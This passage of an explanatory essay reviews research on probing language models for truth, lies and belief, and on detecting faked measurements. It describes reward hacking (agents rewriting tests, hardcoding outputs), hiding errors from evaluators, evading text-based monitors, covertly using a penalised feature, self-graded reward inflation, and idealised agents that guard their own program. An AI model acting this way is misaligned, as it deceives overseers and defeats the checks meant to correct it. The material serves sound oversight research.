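There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect scores. The probes fitted to both kinds of conversation had about 700 examples, while those fitted only to conversations with allies had about 350. Jayabahu did not compare probes fitted to equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from making the labels differ. More seriously, the prompt states the secret, so the successful probe may simply be detecting a copy of it.

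The version in which the model works out the secret was partly a test for simple copying. A prompt might state that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the secret bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma model, a probe for the bit was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect later on, whereas a stated secret was readable by layer 4, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one to do so with rewards failed, so the most striking result still rests on stated secrets.

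A perfect score also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. In a model that had only been told to deceive, the ally-fitted direction was the worse detector of truth but changed the answers more. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have if nobody has yet caught their model deceiving.

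### What the model itself takes to be true

All these experiments used questions to which the model had the right answer, so a probe for truth and a probe for the model's own belief would have given the same results. The two probes would give different results when the model's belief is false, and researchers can give a model false beliefs on purpose.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. It compared a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and training on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar documents that took the claim for granted. It judged how deeply the model believed a claim by whether the model used it in related tasks, maintained it under pressure, and had activations for it that resembled those for true statements.

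A model given a persuasive prompt about a false oven temperature used that temperature when writing oven software, but it often gave up the claim in an argument, and its activations for the claim still differed from those for real knowledge. Editing the model directly did poorly on nearly every test. Training on documents that contained the false claims worked much better. Models trained this way used the false temperature when estimating a bakery's equipment budget, and they mostly kept to such claims even when told that their training had included something false. When measured with probes, the implanted claims resembled real knowledge, except when they contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

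A truth probe can thus classify a falsehood as true because the model has absorbed it. This limits S in the medical chatbot. If the medical literature was wrong about a drug, a feature for "the user is unharmed" may be wrong about the people who take it, even though it doesn't represent anyone's opinion of them. A sceptic could object that the model has learned what documents report, which is another appearance. The bakery budget is evidence against this, because nobody had asked what the documents reported. But the model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Such a model may not have any single thing that deserves to be called its belief.

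Role-play provides a contrasting case, because a model can fluently assert things it has never absorbed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play Darwin and other historical figures. They used a truth probe to measure false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also challenged the model after it made such a claim, and gave it problems whose answers depended on the claim.

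For comparison, they included a case of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour comes to behave badly in general. In this case, the model was trained on harmful medical advice.

| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in the character's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
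| A longer course of character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, while the misaligned model's other two figures cover a wider range of topics. Even so, the difference from the first row is large. A model trained on 300 answers plays Darwin convincingly, but the probe's output hardly changes and the model usually backs down.

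Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the truth probe was tracking what Darwin would say by fitting a second probe to distinguish false claims he would have accepted from false claims he would have rejected. The second probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the two are not the same direction, though unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The character did have some influence, because under every method the claims he would have accepted rose in score relative to those he would have rejected.

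One result also suggests that the probe measures plausibility. After training on the 300 answers, the accepted claims averaged 0.43, nearly halfway to the true statements, although training had raised them by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may respond to how likely or coherent a statement is. A feature for "an educated person might write this" would give a similar intermediate score to the aether, which was once a respectable theory.

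### Lie detectors and obedient wrong answers

Later in 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested for several of these alternatives at once in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, which is the answer the ordinary assistant consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. When the model plays a flat-earther and says the earth is flat, the reply therefore counts as a lie even though it is faithful to the role. They asked each question five times to establish the default belief and dropped the questions on which it was wrong. Their study therefore cannot separate the model's belief from the truth, but it can separate both from what the character believes.

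The researchers collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered both as an ordinary assistant and as one of fifteen characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when every true reply followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt. A probe could succeed on this test by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed the true and false replies after the character's prompt. Some probes kept their scores, and others fell below chance.

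To find out why, they wrote three sets of examples in which the true answer had a property that usually goes with falsehood. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt made the wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the second, the model played a person who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

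| What the probe learned from | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the character's prompt | True answer is less likely | Character believes the false answer | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
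| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The most damaging results are in the last column. All but one of the earlier probes scored a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that didn't, and the exception gave reversed results elsewhere. Raters also look for instruction-following, among other things, in a chatbot's reply, so a probe of this sort could pass confident, well-formatted bad advice for much the same reason a rater would.

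The bottom row shows the researchers' own probe. They added questions that came with an order to give the wrong answer, so in part of the fitting data the true answer was unlikely and went against the order. This is Jayabahu's remedy, and it worked on topics far from the city locations, translations and chemical symbols that the probe had learned from. Its perfect scores in the last three columns are less impressive than its 0.976 for the characters, because the researchers designed the fitting data with those three tests in mind.

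Other confusions remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt. Likelihood, the character's belief and obedience can't explain that result, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified the cause.

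## Can a model's internal activity reveal that a measurement was faked?

The most reliable truth probes had learned from labelled examples in which a model gave a wrong answer on purpose. If an AI system faked its results well enough to fool everyone who checked them, developers would have no such examples. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers could manage without them by measuring the same outcome in several ways. Measurement tampering means making the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome, as when a coding agent can't get its program to pass the tests and rewrites the tests instead.

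### Four datasets with hidden answers

Each example in the four datasets has a text, at least three yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which the researchers hide during training. In a small trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. A larger untrusted set includes both real and faked successes, and all the measurements are positive for both. This split imitates the situation of a developer who first trains a system on human demonstrations, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering, and later rewards it for results it achieves in ways people can't follow.

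The simplest dataset turns the diamond vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and the program then prints the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its contents. In one faked success, the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. The dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The untrusted programs include about 8,000 real successes, 2,000 faked ones and 3,000 whose measurements disagree. The rest have only negative measurements.

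| Dataset | The fact | The measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Whether the diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Programs made only from simple actions that can't fool the measurements |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story will earn its target profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English, without tampering |
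| Text properties | Whether a passage meets a certain condition | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Passages with a smaller range of conditions and instructions |
| Functions | Whether a piece of code is correct | The results of 5 to 10 tests | Code of four lines or fewer |

In the text dataset, a language model adds all three properties to a passage that meets the condition, but under other instructions it can add similar material to a passage that doesn't. In the function dataset, code that should add two numbers might double the first one instead. This code would pass if the tests only tried 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

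For the diamond, S is "the diamond is in the vault" and A is "all three measurements will be positive", so A is about the measurements, not anyone's belief. The researchers score each detector by its AUROC for ranking real successes above faked ones. A detector that responded only to whether the measurements were positive would score 0.5.

The hidden answers are not equally reliable. For the diamond, the researchers can run the program and look in the list. For the stories and the text properties, they relied on GPT-4 for both the measurements and the answers treated as true.

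### Building a detector

Every probing method starts by training a language model to predict from the text what each measurement will be and whether all of them will be positive. Like the predictor in the vault example, the model presumably has to account for any tricks. The predictions had AUROCs above 0.9 on the diamond and story datasets but only 0.75 to 0.84 on the other two.

One simple baseline is to train a model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that it learns the fact and not the measurements. The other is to use the measurement-predicting model's confidence, since that model may be less sure of a positive result that depends on a trick. A probe fitted with the hidden answers provides an upper bound on performance.

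The most successful method trains a probe on the predicting model's activations to detect tampering. The researchers label the whole trusted set "not tampered". They label untrusted examples "tampered" if some measurements are positive and others negative, because a disagreement between measurements that normally agree suggests that someone interfered with at least one of them. They leave all other examples out of the training data. They then apply the probe to examples in which every measurement is positive, hoping that tampering with all the measurements produces activations similar to those produced by tampering with only some.

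A second probe learns to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, which may be real or faked. Faked successes may differ more from the trusted ones than real untrusted ones do, in which case the probe will give them a higher probability of being untrusted. Roger and colleagues call this dirtiness probing.

Another method first removes information about the measurements. Real and faked successes both have positive measurements, so this information can't separate them. The method averages the activations for untrusted examples with all-positive measurements and for the other untrusted examples separately, then deletes the direction between the two averages. It then fits a probe to the trusted examples using the remaining information, which might include the diamond's location.

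The last method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model itself. The model still learns to predict each measurement on all examples. But it learns to predict whether all of them will be positive only from trusted examples and from untrusted ones with at least one negative measurement. Since it is never trained to make this combined prediction on a possible fake, it may base the prediction on whether the diamond is there rather than on the tricks.

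### Results

On the diamond dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four methods beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues give the baseline and ceiling scores only in a chart. They write in one place that the methods almost matched the ceiling and in another that none came close. Their online summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, gives the less favourable assessment.

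A developer would also have to decide which scores count as suspicious without knowing any true answers. On the diamond data, the researchers did this by fitting two bell curves to the scores, one for the fakes and one for the real successes. They aimed to miss 5 percent of the fakes, and actually missed 3.8 percent with one probe and 3.5 percent with the other.

The other datasets were harder. On the stories, all three probing methods beat the baselines but fell well short of the nearly perfect ceiling. Exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly. On the text properties, the probe for evidence of tampering and the dirtiness probe beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling. On the functions, no method beat the simplest baselines.

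One likely reason for the failure on functions is that ordinary bugs also make tests disagree. Code that mishandles empty lists will fail one test and pass the rest, although nobody has tampered with it. The probe would then learn to detect such bugs. Measurements in the text dataset can also disagree by chance. Roger and colleagues don't know whether the failures come from a weakness in the methods or from unrealistic datasets.

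The probe for evidence of tampering stopped working on a variant of the stories, a failure that bears directly on S and A. In this variant, the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would see signs of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned "would the overseer find evidence of tampering" instead of "is there any tampering". Both questions have the same answer on all the probe's training examples, but a successful fake leaves no evidence for the overseer to find, so the probe does not flag it. Training the whole model to detect the disagreements, without first training it to predict measurements, worked much better, and some versions scored 0.90 to 0.95.

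Even the score of 0.93 doesn't show that the researchers found a state concept. Their test excluded any program in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. In the remaining cases, "the diamond is there" and "nobody has faked the readings" are nearly always both true or both false, so a probe that detected either one would score well. The researchers made this exclusion because a developer could use either kind of probe to stop rewarding fakes.

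The models may also have relied on patterns in how the researchers generated the programs. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models made little use of what they already knew about code. The explanation for exclusion fine-tuning is also doubtful, since a version that left out half the procedure scored 0.90.

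### Why several measurements might help

Roger and colleagues think detecting tampering may be easier than getting a model to reveal arbitrary knowledge. Their first reason is that failed tampering can leave traces. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will conflict. A system that honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails will usually produce two pictures of an empty vault.

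The other reason builds on Christiano's idea that real and faked readings agree for different reasons. Roger and colleagues imagine a helper who understands only the model's calculations on the trusted examples. He follows how the model predicts a good shine reading, then has to guess the other readings. If the diamond is there, he recognises the step where the model works out that it is, and he expects the other readings to be good too. If someone has rewritten the shine function, the calculation is unfamiliar and he has no basis for a guess.

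This works only if the model determines once whether the diamond is there, uses that result for every measurement, and does both in the same way on unfamiliar examples. Roger and colleagues call the argument speculative.

The probe for evidence of tampering needs examples in which tampering only partly succeeds, so that the sensors disagree. Suppose a system tampers with three sensors, and each attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three attempts succeed in 51 percent of cases, and the sensors disagree in 48 percent, so there are almost as many usable examples as undetected fakes. If each attempt succeeds 99 percent of the time, the figures are 97 and 3 percent. A system that learns to avoid disagreements therefore removes the data that the probe needs. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers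 could train a copy of the system to tamper and run it somewhere safe.

### One rating, or three with the same flaw

If the only measurement of the medical chatbot's advice is a single mark of "harmed" or "unharmed", no two measurements can disagree, so the probe for evidence of tampering has no examples to learn from. Dirtiness probing would still be possible, because it just needs a trusted set and an untrusted one. But it would work only if the model represented harmful conversations as stranger than harmless ones, which is doubtful when the user is cheerful and the advice is fluent. Roger and colleagues accept that neither of their reasons applies to a single yes-or-no measurement. The reasons might apply to a single video, because its many parts have to be consistent with each other.

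Adding measurements doesn't help if they share a flaw. Suppose two raters read the conversation with the man on blood-pressure tablets, and he fills in a satisfaction survey the same evening. All three give good marks, because he feels well and his stroke is a month away. No failed attempt at faking has left a trace, and the marks agree for much the same reason as they do for users who stay healthy. A method that compared reasons could catch the problem only if the model worked out the drug's effects before predicting the marks. If the model predicted them from his cheerful tone alone, the method would find no difference between him and a user who stays healthy.

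Roger and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it covers only measurements so robust that they would not all fail by chance. The man would need a different sort of measurement, such as a blood-pressure reading a few days later. It would conflict with the survey, and such conflicts could supply examples for a probe. However, Roger and colleagues expect developers to track only consequences that appear soon, perhaps within a week, and many harms take longer. A reviewer commenting on the online summary doubted that robust, redundant measurements are possible for most important tasks people want AI systems to do.

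### Later work on faked results

The same reviewer was disappointed that so few researchers had used the datasets. The paper had two citations at the time, although the reviewer planned to include results on the datasets in a forthcoming paper. Several studies from 2026 address related problems with their own data, and their scores are higher because the conditions are easier.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) checks whether a model's behaviour on a new input can be traced to trusted data. Its AUROCs for language models were above 0.98, but mainly for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted by an attacker. A backdoor's trigger need not involve any fact the model has to work out, so these results may not carry over to detecting faked measurements.

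*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the case of the coding agent that rewrites its tests. The researchers collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, which they told to make the tests pass by any means necessary. It could edit the tests in one version, while in the other it could not but could write code that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected answers. Another AI model labelled most of the attempts, and the researchers fitted detectors to the activations recorded as Qwen wrote the code.

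| Evidence the detector used | AUROC, averaged over problems |
|---|---|
| Activations only | 0.987 |
| Features of the finished files only | 0.985 |
| Both | 0.997 |

The second row shows why these figures can't be compared with the 0.93 for the diamonds. Anyone who examined the files could get almost the same score, so most of the cheating was visible there. The detectors also learned from labelled examples of cheating, which Roger and colleagues didn't use. Those labels recorded what a judge could see in the files, so a cheat that no judge could recognise would have had the wrong label.

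One result supports the idea behind the probe for evidence of tampering. When Jiang and colleagues counted only successful cheats as positive examples, their activation detectors scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts to cheat on editable tests. When they also counted failed attempts, the scores rose to between 0.96 and 0.998. Failed attempts are useful examples of cheating, and a detector trained to treat them as honest can rank cheats below honest work.

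Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, avoided labelling individual answers. They fitted a monitor to activations from two models, one trained on harmless data and the other only on examples of cheating, then applied it to models trained on mixtures of both kinds of data. Such a monitor could learn to recognise which training a model had received rather than whether a particular answer cheats.

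Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for something nearer to S and A in coding models whose tests had known loopholes. They asked a model whether a program solved its task and whether the tests would accept it, and AI judges scored how strongly each answer showed the relevant ability. The researchers then found a direction in the activations for each ability, with AUROCs of 0.86 for assessing correctness and 0.90 for predicting acceptance. The judges' scores for the two abilities were related but far from identical. A model can score high on assessing correctness when it identifies a program as wrong, so the first direction indicates that the model is assessing correctness, not whether it has judged the program correct.

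Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when a system has an incentive to evade the detector, which Roger and colleagues had not done. They subtracted a detector's score from the reward during further training. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the solutions that passed the tests had cheated. With a strong penalty based on activations, the share fell to between 1 and 5 percent, and the number of honest solutions that passed rose. The weakest penalty they tried had almost no effect. When the penalty came from a detector that relied on the words in the files, the model stopped writing comments in its code, and that detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation detector that had not been used in the training still flagged 96 percent of the cheats. The longest of these runs lasted 360 training steps, and nobody deliberately designed an attack on the activation detectors.

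## Why does the gap matter more for goals than for beliefs?

Detectors of faked results judge one result at a time. Some researchers also hope to read a model's goals, which would let developers predict what it will do where nobody can check. Confusing S with A is more dangerous in a goal than in a belief. A belief that tracks appearances is wrong in separating cases, which may be rare, but a system that aims at good appearances has a reason to create them.

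### The same feature as a belief and as a goal

Suppose the medical chatbot's belief about users' health is based on a feature that tracks how healthy they look to the raters. It will be wrong about the man with the blood-pressure tablets. How often it makes such mistakes depends on how many people like him write in, and the belief doesn't make them more likely to do so. Later evidence can also correct the belief. If the chatbot has to predict the man's hospital bills, its prediction will be too low, and training on the actual bills will change the weights that produced the mistake.

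Now suppose the chatbot uses the same feature as its goal. It compares possible replies and picks the one that will make the user look best to the raters. This favors replies that make him look better than he is, so the gap between how he looks and how he is no longer arises only by accident. When the chatbot learns that the man has had a stroke, it can correct its belief about him. But it has no reason to correct its goal, which it achieved when the raters approved of the conversation. Knowing more about strokes may even help it find replies whose harm appears only after the raters have finished.

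*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this asymmetry in general terms. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back" at them. Training therefore pushes very different systems towards similar, accurate pictures of the world. Nothing similar corrects a goal that earns high rewards in training but leads to bad results elsewhere. Rewards from people cannot reliably correct it, because a system can also earn them by deceiving people.

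The contrast between goals and beliefs is not absolute. A false belief can last indefinitely if nothing contradicts it, as when nobody detects a harm. And developers can change a goal from outside. If they phone users a month later and retrain the chatbot on the answers, the stroke will lower its reward, but this depends on the developers deciding to call. Yudkowsky also denies that training on a reward reliably produces a system that wants that reward. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet people mostly pursue other things. His argument therefore gives better support for the claim that an appearance goal would go uncorrected than for the claim that training will produce one.

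Mislabelling a goal also does more harm than mislabelling a belief. Suppose a developer finds the chatbot's goal feature, sees that it is active whenever the chatbot has helped someone, and labels it "goal: keep users unharmed". The label describes the chatbot's behaviour well in ordinary conversations, so her colleagues let the chatbot advise on prescriptions without review. They wanted to know its goal because they could not check all its advice, but the label is false in the cases they would fail to catch.

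### Taking the best of many plans

A simple calculation shows how quickly a search can turn rare errors into common ones. Let one plan in 1,000 harm the user, fool the raters and get a higher score than every honest plan. A system that picks a plan at random has a 0.1 percent chance of picking a fooling plan. A system that draws *n* plans at random and takes the one with the best score will pick a fooling plan whenever there is at least one among them, so the chance is

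1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Plans compared | Chance that the best-scoring plan fools the raters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

A monitor that used the same scores to check 10,000 random plans would misjudge only about ten of them, but using the scores to choose the best of those plans would lead to a harmful choice almost every time. Better raters help, but a larger search can cancel the improvement. If only one plan in 10,000 fools the raters, the chance of a harmful choice among 10,000 plans falls to 63 percent, but it rises above 99.99 percent again with 100,000 plans.

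The calculation depends heavily on assuming that fooling plans outscore all honest ones. Suppose instead that half of all plans are honest and get full marks, the fooling plans also get full marks, and the system breaks ties at random. The chance of a harmful choice then never exceeds about 0.2 percent, however many plans the system compares. The risk in a real task therefore depends on whether dishonesty can earn more than the best honest answer. An honest reply can get top marks from the user with two cold remedies, who is happy to hear the truth. But the man with the tablets wants to hear that he can stop taking them, and only a false reply can tell him so.

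Real systems don't draw plans independently either. A model that mostly imitates good doctors may almost never produce a fooling plan, while a search that builds on its own successes may find one sooner than the formula predicts. Developers could avoid the problem by not building systems that search for plans people can't understand. Christiano and colleagues considered this for the diamond vault but worried that such searches might be so effective that someone would run them anyway.

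### Agents that can edit what they see

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what ideal agents would do if they could alter their own observations. Their agents consider every computable environment that fits their experience and choose the actions with the highest expected value. Each agent has a "delusion box" between the world and its senses. At every step, the agent chooses an action and writes a small program that determines how the box changes what the agent sees.

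| Agent | What counts as success | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes, to make observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, since it learns little from observations it wrote itself |

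For the reward-seeking agent, let *P* be the probability it gives to having such a box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries the box, it expects more than *P*. If it doesn't, it expects less than *P*·r̄ + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that it would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

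P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that otherwise expects half the maximum reward will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and perhaps earlier.

The reward-seeking agent changes only its reward signal, so it still sees the rest of the world accurately. It can know that the diamond is gone and still fully achieve its goal. The goal-seeking agent is the closest parallel to a mislabelled goal. Its designers might call its goal "keep the diamond safe", but its measure of success depends only on observations, which the box can supply even when there is no diamond.

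Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the agent either stays as it is or turns into a trivial program that always sets the observed reward to zero. The ideal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program. It can give itself full reward as long as it stays intact, so it only has to protect its control of the box.

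These arguments concern idealised agents that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau say that most of the arguments are not proofs. The arguments also take each agent's goal as given, so they show where a goal based on observations would lead, but not that training a neural network produces such a goal. A knowledge-seeking agent would also be of little use to a patient, because its goal does not depend on whether he is well.

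Bill Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends basing an agent's goal on its model of the world instead. ("Wireheading" means manipulating one's own reward signal.) An agent that knows it has faked a picture of a diamond would then gain nothing from the picture. Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, but he points out that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways, like a person who tries to dry his hair with a pistol because he thinks it is a hair dryer. With a trained network, someone also has to find the part of its model that represents the diamond, or the user's health. If they pick an appearance concept by mistake, the goal will again be about appearances.

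Although the chatbot has no delusion box, it writes about half of every transcript the raters read, so it can influence their ratings. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) state a simple condition under which an agent earns more reward by influencing a measurement than by doing the task. Suppose one action is always available and always produces the maximum measured reward of 1, while honest work earns at most *r* per step, with *r* below 1. Each step of honest work then earns the agent at least 1 − *r* less than manipulating the measurement would. Giving future rewards more weight doesn't change this, because the agent can manipulate the measurement at every later step whatever it does now. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, but some training methods come close to satisfying them. When Africa and Ting used two small language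 models' own grades as their rewards, the models gave themselves inflated grades.

### When hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues apply the same idea to people who see only part of what an agent does. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let *J* be the average true value of following a policy, and let *J*_obs be the average value that the observer would assign after seeing the evidence. *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the average overestimation and underestimation errors. It follows that

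J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training on the observer's judgments favours policies with a high *J*_obs. Lang and colleagues name two ways this can go wrong, both defined relative to a reference policy, such as the one with the highest true value.

- Deceptive inflation: *J*_obs and *E*⁺ are both higher. The agent looks better, and the observer overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: *E*⁻ and *J* are both lower. The observer underestimates the agent less, but the results are worse.

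They prove that the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults if it is not actually the best. (The theorem assumes that each course of events always produces the same evidence.) The equation above shows why. Compared with the best policy, the best-looking one has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J*, so *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger, which means the observer overestimates it more or underestimates it less.

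In their software example, an agent installs some drivers, which is worth 1 point, and may then try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points, failure subtracts 5, and a failure with hidden error messages subtracts 6, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures. Successes still appear in the log when errors are hidden, so if the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

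| What the agent does | CUDA succeeds 50% of the time, evaluator suspects hiding at 50%: true value / judged value | CUDA succeeds 10% of the time, evaluator suspects hiding at 90%: true value / judged value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 / −2.0 | 1.0 / −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

In the middle column, logging errors has the highest true value, but hiding them has the highest judged value. After a hidden failure, the true total is −5. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers, which would give a total of 1, so on average she judges the result to be −2. Moderate suspicion doesn't prevent this deceptive inflation, since hiding errors looks best until her suspicion exceeds five-sixths (about 83 percent).

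A more suspicious evaluator can prevent deception but cause the opposite fault, which appears in the last column. The CUDA installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But if it stops, the log looks the same as if it had hidden a failure, and the suspicious evaluator marks it down severely. The agent therefore scores best by attempting the installation in full view. This fault is called overjustification. A medical chatbot might similarly recommend needless tests because raters distrust short answers.

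### What a reader of goals has to show

To show that a model's goal is the user's health, a researcher or an automatic tool has to name the right feature and show that it affects which action the model chooses. They also have to show that the model chooses the action that is better for the user's health when health and the appearance of health favour different actions.

A researcher can find out what affects a choice by changing one thing and seeing whether the choice changes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, did this with a language model that assessed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then made its decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the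 model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the score dropped sharply. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Someone who judged the model by its rewritten applications would have missed that it was using nationality.

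Even if S affects the chatbot's choices, that doesn't reveal its goal, because a chatbot that wants only good ratings may also use S. The reader can instead compare the chatbot's replies, rather than the feature's activity, across the two earlier versions of a medical record that only the chatbot sees. If the chatbot is pursuing the raters' approval and knows they can't see the record, it should make the same choice in both versions.

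She also needs cases where the two goals lead to different choices, because a gap between the fact and its appearance isn't enough. Suppose one reply gives a user a 90 percent chance of being well and appears to do so, while another gives him a 20 percent chance but appears to give him 70. The second reply looks much better than it is, but a model would choose the first whether it cared about health or approval. The choice would distinguish the two goals only if the harmful reply looked better than the good one, say 95 percent. Similarly, if CUDA succeeds half the time but the evaluator's suspicion is 90 percent, logging errors has both the highest true value and the highest judged value, so a software agent that logs them might have either goal.

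Testing random plans is a poor way to find ones that fool the raters. If one plan in 1,000 fools them, a test on 1,000 random plans has a 37 percent chance of including none. The reader would do better to examine the plans that score highest after a long search, because those are the ones the system will carry out. But she then needs another way to tell what the plans lead to, because the search has exploited the raters' scores.

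### Well-informed raters and small errors

Pursuing approval is harmless in the extreme case that Lang and colleagues identify, where the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and how the world works, and reasons perfectly. Her judgments are then right on average even if she observes nothing. In the software example, she would know that an agent that always tries CUDA and hides errors has failed whenever the log shows nothing. She would value that policy at 3.0 and prefer the policy that doesn't hide errors, at 3.5. But a developer would read an agent's goals hoping to learn whether it hides its errors, which this evaluator must already know.

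Imperfect raters can be good enough if their errors are small for every plan. Suppose each score is within 0.05 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The plan with the highest score is then at most 0.10 worse than the best plan, because its own score may be 0.05 too high and the best plan's score 0.05 too low. This holds for a search of any size, but not if the errors are small only on average. If one plan in 1,000 deserves zero but gets a perfect score, and all the other scores are exact, the average error is 0.001, yet a long search will almost certainly choose a disastrous plan. Raters may come close to keeping every error small for common medicines, but probably not for plans unlike any they have seen.

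Developers could also correct for what evaluators don't see, by modeling an evaluator's beliefs and inferring her values from her feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in such a model cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the feedback would determine those values if the model were correct. The software example doesn't meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the feedback reveals only an average of the values she places on the two outcomes. That average is compatible with an enormous value for succeeding with the messages off, and an agent trained on that value would switch them off. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings, two of them from this example. It led to the best policy in three, once by what they considered luck, and in the fourth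 the agent still hid its errors.

### Approval by design

Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that developers might deliberately build agents that seek approval. In the version given in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that its human operator would consider best "upon reflection", rather than trying to bring about a future in which the operator is pleased. Because the operator's rating applies to the action itself, the agent gains nothing by planning to deceive him later, unless he would approve of that plan. Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder. An operator who rated actions carelessly would get a careless agent, which he could notice and correct, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against him.

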